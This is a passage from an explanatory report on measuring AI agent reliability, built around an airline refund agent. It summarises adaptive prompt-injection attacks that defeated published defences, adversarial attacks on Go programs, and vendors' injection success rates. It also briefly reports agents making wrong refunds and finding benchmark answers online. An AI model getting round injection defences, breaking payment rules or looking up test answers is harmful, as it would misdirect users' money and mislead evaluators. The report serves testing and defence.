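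In the team's automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best texts to produce the next batch. One version has a language model rewrite the most successful texts, and another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. The team also held an online contest with more than 500 human attackers. These are some of the results for prompt injection.

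| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless task, to see whether the document alone triggers the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

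A benchmark's ready-made attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. Developers often use known attacks while building a defence, so testing it on similar ones mostly measures how well it handles attacks its developers already knew about. Many of the successful attack texts also resembled routine office notices, so a detector strict enough to block them would have blocked harmless messages too.

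On a selected set of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the contestants together succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven because several hundred people have more chances than one program, but it shows that passing an automated test is not enough to establish that a defence is robust.

The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the team tested them on different tasks. They also do not measure how much a real attack would cost, since the team deliberately put no tight limit on computing power. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which stop unsophisticated attackers. Their results are strong evidence that a defence can be weak even when few attacks from a fixed list succeed against it.

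### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a favorable test of the hope that models will become harder to fool as they become more capable. Programs play Go far better than people do, they train by playing against an opponent, and there are far fewer legal moves than letters a person could write.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network they could query freely without seeing its parameters. The second program used less than 14 percent as much training compute as KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo played at superhuman strength. It still won 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

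The attacker loses to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo by getting it to surround an area with a large ring of stones. KataGo then fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. Human experts learned to use the same attack without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained against, which is why practicing on an imitation of the refund agent could help find attacks that work on the real one.

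Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. For one of them, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The new version never lost in a fixed test against the original attacker. But after Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, the attacker won 92 percent of games. This further training used 8 percent of the compute that had gone into the defence.

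A second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final version beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker won 81 percent of games against it with less than 5 percent of the defender's compute. The third defence, a different type of neural network, was vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

The defences made attacks harder to find and less dependable. One attacker that beat the nine-round version in 90 percent of games won only 42 percent when the program searched 65,536 positions for every move. This protection may be enough for a system whose owner can limit each loss. The experiments are little help in estimating how often a language model will fail, but they are good evidence that a system with excellent average performance can still have bad worst cases.

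### Success rates and the number of attempts

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker was allowed. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, with strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred.

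If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p$ at 4.7 percent, that gives 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, most likely because attacks succeed easily in some situations and fail in others however often the attacker tries. The refund agent's average of one success per 100 attempts could hide similar differences. Every type of letter might work 1 percent of the time, or one type in 100 might always work. In the second case, a fraudster who finds that type can make 300 attempts and collect 300 refunds rather than three. Testers should therefore repeat each successful attack to see how often it works.

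AI companies publish prompt-injection rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The table gives 2026 figures. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8's browser agent come from VentureBeat. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The rest come from TechFeed and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

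| Model | Test | Attackers' success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a computer screen | 17.8% with one attempt; 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | 31.5% per attempt; 0.5% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.5% with one attempt; 5.5% within 15 |
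| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.2% with one attempt; 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions typed by the user | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 3.77% |

Models have improved on the shared benchmark, and current ones are much harder to attack than Nasr and colleagues' results might suggest. But while Opus 4.6 resisted every attack as a coding agent, attacks usually succeeded eventually when it operated a screen. Because the attack success rate depends on how a model is used, the airline has to test its own agent. It should also find out which safeguards the published rate includes. Opus 5's result of zero was for Anthropic's own software, and an airline that connects the model to its own tools may not get the same protection.

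The companies also count successful attacks differently. VentureBeat distinguishes the share of attempts that succeed from a stricter measure, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The attacks differ too. Gray Swan's newer benchmark uses 1,130 attack patterns in 28 scenarios. OpenAI tested direct attacks on GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, whereas its card for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one type of connection. The figures of 2.0 and 3.77 percent therefore don't show that one company's model is about twice as safe as the other's.

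Even a result of zero does not rule out a low failure rate. If Opus 5's true failure rate on similar scenarios were 2 percent, there would still be about a 7 percent chance of seeing no failures in 129. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Penetration tests and estimates of harm

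Companies often hire specialists to break into their systems and report how they did it, which is called a penetration test. A single success proves that a flaw exists. If one hidden instruction makes an airline's AI agent pay $900 on a $400 ticket, the airline knows that it needs a limit on payments, however rarely the instruction works.

Such a test does not normally show how much the flaw matters. To estimate that, the airline needs the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the average loss from each success. With 300 attempts, a 1 percent success rate and an average loss of $900, the expected loss is $2,700. The codeshare error costs more. If each of its 40 monthly failures overpays an honest customer by $500, the airline loses $20,000 a month without being attacked, and a penetration test would probably not reveal this.

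A fraudster who found a method that always worked could take $270,000 with the same 300 attempts, which makes the comparison less reassuring. The airline should therefore calculate its losses for several success rates and numbers of attempts.

The penetration test itself can provide much of the evidence if the specialists are asked to record every attempt, including failures, and to continue after their first success. They would then report how many attack campaigns succeeded within 1, 10 and 300 attempts. Those figures would apply to fraudsters with about the same skill, access and patience as the specialists, but a more determined group could do better.

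## Testing whether results repeat and whether faults are tolerated

A fraudster who makes 300 attempts on the refund agent needs only one to work, whereas an honest customer sends a request once and needs the agent to get it right. The airline therefore has to know whether the agent will handle a request correctly again after doing so in testing.

### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose two agents each have an average success rate of 50 percent. The first always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The second has a 50 percent chance of solving any task on each run. Over five runs of a randomly chosen task, the first agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding every time, while the second has a chance of 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent.

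Researchers describe this difference with two measures. If $p_t$ is the chance of success in one run of task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right] \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. With five runs, the first agent scores 50 percent on both measures, while the second scores 97 percent on pass@5 and 3 percent on pass^5. pass@k suits work in which someone can check several results and keep a good one, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests. It is also the fraudster's measure. For refunds, pass^k is more informative.

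Testers can't observe $p_t$ directly, but if they run a task $n$ times and $c$ runs succeed, they can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With three successes in five runs, three of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30 percent. Squaring the observed success rate of 60 percent would give 36 percent, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

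The airline's refund agent fails on 40 percent of codeshare requests. It may always fail on the same tickets, or it may have a 40 percent chance of failing on any ticket. If each customer writes in once, both kinds of agent make about the same number of mistakes in a month, but the airline can respond to them differently. It can find out which kind it has by running 100 of the requests five times each. If the agent always fails on the same tickets, about 60 requests will come out right every time and 40 will come out wrong every time, and engineers can look for what those 40 have in common. If every ticket has a 40 percent chance of failure, only about eight requests will come out right in all five runs and about one will come out wrong in all five. No rule for choosing which tickets to refer would then help much unless it referred them all.

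Random failures are also unfair. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, gives the example of an airline's AI agent that approves a refund request in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two. Two customers in identical circumstances could then get different answers, which exposes the airline to legal claims.

### Errors over many steps

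An agent that is right 99 percent of the time at each step has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step task, assuming that errors are independent and any error ruins the task. Agents sometimes notice their mistakes, and if this one repaired half of its errors, its chance would rise to 61 percent. But an early mistake can also cause later ones, for example when the agent looks up the wrong booking and reasons correctly from it.

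The refund agent's tasks are short. If a refund takes six steps, the agent's overall success rate of 98.6 percent corresponds to about 99.8 percent per step. To meet the airline's limit of one wrong payment in 10,000 without any checks, the agent could make an error in at most one of every 60,000 steps.

### Why identical requests get different results

A language model scores every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which should make the output repeatable.

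In practice, the scores themselves vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Each score depends on a vast number of additions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that the results of these additions can vary with how many other requests the server is processing and how the chip schedules its work.

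These differences rarely matter unless two tokens have almost the same score. Then the model may write "check" in one run and "refund" in the next, and everything after that word builds on a different text. Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes this source of variation but usually runs slower. It does not make the agent more accurate, because the agent repeats its mistakes too. Customers also seldom word the same request identically, so they may still get different results.

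### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all. These are the main ones.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources | For outcomes: $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$ |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users reword a request | $\min(A_{\text{changed}}/A_{\text{normal}},\, 1)$ |
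| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | $1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$ |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks its rules, and how badly | $1 - vs$ |

Here $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeeded, and $A$ is accuracy. The agent's confidence in run $i$ is $c_i$, from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The share of runs with a violation is $v$, and the average severity of those violations is $s$. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

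The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench is much closer to the refund agent's job. A simulated customer asks an airline's agent to change a booking or pay a refund, and the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

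The team ran each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. An older language model, GPT-4o, reworded each task five ways, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. Software injected faults such as timeouts into 20 percent of calls. In other runs, it changed the data format, such as from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

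AI agents' overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months, while their accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, shows that across both benchmarks the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, but their reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced.

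Progress differed greatly between dimensions:

- Consistency improved little, and small models were often as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.
- Most models scored close to the maximum for tolerating faults and changed formats. Rewording a request had much more varied effects, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to a different web search.
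- Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to the tasks that succeed, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. An airline needs discrimination if it wants the agent to pass doubtful cases to staff.
- Newer models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

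### What the airline scores mean

The dashboard has separate pages on the airline tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Their scores are consistent with three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5 percent matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of 26 tasks. Readers can therefore use the scores to work out how many tasks each model solved every time.

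| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Tasks solved in all three runs (calculated) | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks with mixed results (calculated) | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks failed in all three runs (calculated) | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
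| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tolerance of injected faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tolerance of reworded requests | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Runs that broke a rule | 64% | 5% | 6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku gets a respectable consistency score mainly by failing the same tasks every time. An agent that failed every task would score a perfect 1. Across both benchmarks, the least accurate agent on the dashboard scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while GPT-5.5 scores 0.71. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure consistency separately from accuracy, and predictable failures are easier to manage. But the score can stay flat while an agent becomes much more useful. GPT-5.5 solves at least 15 more airline tasks every time than Claude 3 Haiku does, yet its consistency score is only 0.07 higher.

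The measure also scores agents too high when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance of succeeding at each task should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.2, because chance alone often produces four or five matching results. The formula in an earlier version of the paper scored some tasks too low. It gave 0 to any task with mixed results, even if the agent succeeded four times out of five, and was corrected after four readers pointed out the mistake.

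The perfect scores for tolerating faults are weak evidence. In the paper's pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery, before it returns anything to the agent. With faults injected into 20 percent of calls, the agent receives a fault in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2 percent, of them. If a task takes ten calls, four tasks out of five will contain no fault for the agent to handle.

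With only 26 tasks, a model that solves one more in every run gains almost four percentage points in accuracy, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The team also tested only one agent design on each benchmark, and a different design could change the results. On GAIA, the team found and blocked several ways for agents to look up the answers, including through online copies of the benchmark.

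GPT-5.5's safety score of 0.96 on the airline tasks is less reassuring than it looks. It broke a rule in only 5 of the 78 runs, but the average severity of those violations was 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Claude 3 Haiku broke rules much more often, but its violations were only slightly more severe, averaging 0.7.

### Injecting faults into agents

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that engineers cause faults deliberately because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study in a live system. Doing this in a running system is called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies the idea to agents, traces it to a set of Netflix tools called the Simian Army.

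Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentChaos*, inject faults into the replies that an agent receives from its language model. Their software intercepts each reply on its way back over the network, so they do not have to change the agent's code. It can produce six kinds of fault:

- a server error or a timeout, which stops the reply from arriving normally;
- an empty reply, or one cut off after 30 percent of its length;
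- garbled characters, or a reply in the wrong format.

A fault can affect either the model's text or its instructions to a tool. It can occur once, on every call, on 30 percent of calls, or on the first three calls. These variations and 17 special cases, such as combined faults, make up 65 tests. According to IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the project's code repository, the software checks afterwards whether each fault occurred and excludes the tasks in which it did not. Otherwise, an agent could appear to tolerate a fault it never encountered.

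The team tested four multi-agent systems with four language models. The table shows how many percentage points each combination lost on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, averaged over the faults.

| System | Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Agents pass the work along a fixed sequence | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
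| MAD | Agents debate the answer | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Agents hold a conversation | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Agents divide up the task and revise the division | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

The ranking of the systems was not the same for all four models, although the project's web page describes it as identical. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the others. The figures do support the view that a fixed sequence is fragile. MapCoder lost at least 24 points more than any other system with every model, and changing the model made a difference of less than three points. Similarly, *MAS-FIRE* (2026) reports that designs in which agents go back over their work neutralized more than 40 percent of the faults that caused a complete collapse in one-way sequences.

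Tan and colleagues found that agents usually noticed server errors and timeouts and tried again. But cut-off replies looked like valid output, so agents passed them on. These replies caused the largest losses, and attempts to diagnose them from the results were right only 4.3 percent of the time.

*AgentCheck* (2026) found the same pattern in faults that affect an agent's tools. It tested five agents ten times on each of 12 faults. On average, the agents passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten runs when a tool failed outright, depending on the fault, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when a tool returned bad data. These agents used fairly small or older models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

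The airline should therefore spend more effort on plausible wrong answers than on crashes. It can inject these faults into its test copy of the refund agent.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment sent but not confirmed | A timeout | The agent looks up the payment before trying again |
| Policy cut short | The refund rule without its exceptions | The agent notices the missing end and refers the case |
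| Old booking data | A cancelled ticket that still appears valid | The agent compares the date of the record with the customer's letter |
| Empty search result | No booking under a correct reference | The agent reports a problem and does not tell the customer that the booking doesn't exist |

Engineers should choose where the faults occur. The airline's operating envelope allows for a timeout in one of every 50 payment calls, so 500 ordinary test requests would include about ten timeouts. If engineers instead make the payments tool time out once in each request, they get 500 chances to see a double refund.

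Finding the cause of a failure afterwards is harder. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) gave language models logs from agents with injected faults and asked them to pick the fault from a list of ten. The best model was right in 24.8 percent of cases, so an operator that relies on a language model for diagnosis will often fix the wrong part of its system.

### Silent hardware errors

A defective chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error. The effect depends on which bit changes. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by less than one ten-millionth, which will almost never affect a refund. Flipping the first bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which may produce obvious nonsense. The dangerous errors are those in between, which leave the model's reply fluent but make the refund amount wrong.

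Data center operators can look for defective chips by running calculations with known answers on every machine. They can also flip bits deliberately to see which flips a model tolerates. The airline rents its model, so it cannot inspect the hardware. Comparing two runs of the same request will not identify a bad chip, because healthy machines also give different answers. The best the airline can do is send a fixed set of requests regularly and watch for a rise in errors.

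### Whether capability brings reliability

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. Rabanser and colleagues accept that making models more capable would solve this problem if it led to perfect accuracy, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. But they argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy, and that researchers keep devising harder tasks as models improve.

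The reply understates how much accuracy helps before it is perfect. If an agent's accuracy is $a$, its pass^k is at least $1 - k(1-a)$, however its failures are distributed. The refund agent's accuracy of 98.6 percent guarantees a pass^5 of at least 93 percent, and 99.99 percent would guarantee at least 99.95 percent. In the airline results, a model that solves 18 tasks every time is far more reliable, in the ordinary engineering sense, than one that solves three. The finding that reliability has barely improved depends partly on measures designed to exclude accuracy.

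Capability is also rising fast. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates a time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models, mostly on software tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

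A 50 percent success rate is far too low for paying refunds, however. In a rough model where failure is equally likely in every minute of a task, a horizon of 27 hours at 50 percent success shrinks to 8.7 hours at 80 percent, 23 minutes at 99 percent and 14 seconds at 99.99 percent. To reach 99.99 percent on a refund that takes a clerk five minutes, the horizon would have to be about 21 times longer. At the current rate of doubling, that is 16 months away, which is soon enough to take the argument from capability seriously. But the calculation assumes that progress on software carries over to refunds and that failures depend on a task's length, although a misread fare rule can spoil even the shortest task.

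The argument that stronger models make systems more robust is weakest for faults outside the model. *MAS-FIRE* found that they did not always do so. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its faults on incidents in 1,774 public projects that connect agents to tools. Under these faults, the larger of two related models did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one, and how the surrounding software handled errors seemed to matter more. Two models are a small sample, and newer ones may do better. But when a payment to an airline times out, even a perfect model cannot determine whether the payment went through unless the airline provides a way to check.

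## Testing for rare conditions and deciding how much testing is enough

Engineers can deliberately make the payments tool time out because they already know it sometimes does. Testing the refund agent under rare conditions is harder, and it is harder still to know how long it must run without failures for the run to be meaningful evidence of reliability. Driverless cars are the best-documented case. Their operators must report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also publishes its mileage.

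### A flood, a school run and a power cut

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed but kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of this one event, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) it filed with NHTSA. On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This moved the condition outside the operating envelope while the company worked on a permanent fix.

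A system must detect when it is outside its envelope and stop, but it does not have to perform well there. The car detected the water but did not stop. The refund agent can be tested for this with a batch of group bookings and letters in French, all of which it should refer to staff.

Other rare conditions are unusual combinations of ordinary things inside the operating envelope. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to the opening summary of NHTSA's *Investigation* PE26001, it was drop-off time, other children and a crossing guard were nearby, several vehicles were double-parked, and the child ran out from behind one of them. Waymo reported minor injuries. A car in a city often encounters each of these conditions, but rarely all of them at once.

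Suppose one refund request in 20 includes a blurred receipt, one in 20 concerns a ticket bought partly with a voucher, and one in 20 follows a change of passenger name. If the three are independent, one request in 8,000 will have all of them. The airline will get such a request about once a month, but a random test of 2,000 requests has only a 22 percent chance of containing one.

The third kind of event affects every copy of a system at once. On December 20, 2025, a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many requested checks at the same time that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. *Waymos froze,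 blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

A backlog grows whenever cars request checks faster than staff can answer them. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives five. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait half an hour. Testing one car at one dead traffic light would not reveal this problem, even if engineers repeated the test 7,000 times. Smaller power cuts had not revealed it either, since Waymo says its checks had worked well in those.

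According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school center that studies technology, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street might mean moving them in a particular order. This is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars would hesitate less. Its account does not give the number of stranded cars or the length of the delays.

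A snowstorm could do the same to the airline. Thousands of customers would write on one day, and the agent would refer all the confusing cases to the same few clerks. To test for this, engineers have to replay a whole day's requests at full volume, with the clerks included.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent handles $n$ test requests without a failure, and each request independently has a probability $p$ of failing. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. If a particular value of $p$ would make a clean run very unlikely, the clean run is evidence against that value. By convention, the upper limit is the value that gives a clean run a 5 percent chance:

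$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 2,000 requests without a failure, the airline can say with 95 percent confidence only that the agent fails on fewer than about one in 670 requests.

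The airline's limit is one wrong payment in 10,000 requests. To show that the system meets this limit, the airline needs to test it on 30,000 requests, or three months of traffic, without a wrong payment. If any wrong payments occur, the test has to be longer.

| Failures in the test | Requests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

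A good agent can easily fail the shortest test, which allows no mistakes in 30,000 requests. If its true rate is one wrong payment in 100,000, ten times better than the airline requires, it still has a 26 percent chance of failing. The same agent has only an 8 percent chance of failing the longer test, which allows one mistake in 47,000 requests.

The airline must choose between these tests before it starts. If it plans for 30,000 requests and extends the test to 47,000 only after seeing a failure, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 percent to nearly 8 percent.

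Someone also has to check the answers. At five minutes each, 30,000 refunds would take a clerk 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. If the clerk notices only 80 percent of wrong payments, finding none in the run shows that the error rate is below one in 8,000 rather than one in 10,000.

The airline could save most of this effort by choosing a less demanding standard, such as making fewer errors than its clerks. If the clerks get one refund in 200 wrong, handling 600 requests without an error is enough to show that the agent is better.

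### When testing takes too long

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND. US drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

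Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take far longer, because a fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting cars into service.

Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot feasibly show that software fails no more than about once in a billion hours, as an aircraft's flight controls require. The test would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

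Engineers often try to avoid such long tests by combining several less reliable parts. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli object that programs written separately may still fail on the same inputs, and that proving they don't takes as much testing as measuring the combined system directly.

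The objection is stronger for two copies of one language model, because they share all their parameters. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. They also describe a driving simulation in which researchers injected errors into the parts that detect objects and locate the car. An error in one part raised the error rate in others, so statistical models that treated the parts as independent fitted the data worse.

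The airline can test whether the refund agent meets its limit of one in 10,000, but it might not be able to test a limit on catastrophes. If it will accept one catastrophic failure in ten years, or one in 1.2 million requests, it needs 3.6 million requests without a catastrophic failure to show that the agent meets that limit. Those requests would take 30 years to arrive. A fixed cap on payments therefore suits catastrophes better than a target rate.

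### Evidence from 271 million driverless miles

Driverless cars now have mileage that looked out of reach in 2016. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
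|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo says this is 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three serious crashes against an expected 58. By the method used in the table of test lengths, three events in 271.3 million miles put the upper limit on the serious crash rate at about 0.029 per million miles. Even that limit is only a seventh of the human rate. Counting serious crashes can give an answer sooner than counting deaths because serious crashes happen much more often.

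The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it is not enough to answer RAND's question. Waymo's page combines deaths with serious injuries, and RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. It found, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles. It counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, because companies report much smaller bumps than drivers do. Across several companies' cars, only 22 percent of 736 crashes met this standard.

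Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

Together, these figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets, but much weaker evidence about rare conditions. The human crash rates that Waymo uses exclude freeways. The crash figures also leave out failures in which the car hits nothing, such as blocking a street in a power cut or driving into a closed lane. And Waymo's software changed over the years the figures cover, so no single version drove all the miles.

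### Failures that come in clusters

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, but copies of the same software often fail together. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns 3,871 Waymo cars that could drive into freeway construction zones. The company reviewed one event in Phoenix on April 11, five more there on April 19, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Because 12 of these 13 events occurred on two days, they provide less evidence about how often the cars fail than 13 unrelated events would. Their number depends heavily on how many confusing road closures there happened to be.

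The number of runs without a failure can overstate how much has been tested, because many runs may repeat the same situation. If 30,000 refund requests come from 100 cancelled flights, the agent has been tested on only 100 situations, many times each.

Pan and colleagues show how much clustering can change a conclusion. They reanalyzed 479 disengagements from autonomous mode that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company, they modeled the number of disengagements in month $t$ as

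$$N_t \sim \text{Poisson}\big(x_t\, e^{\alpha + \beta t}\big)$$

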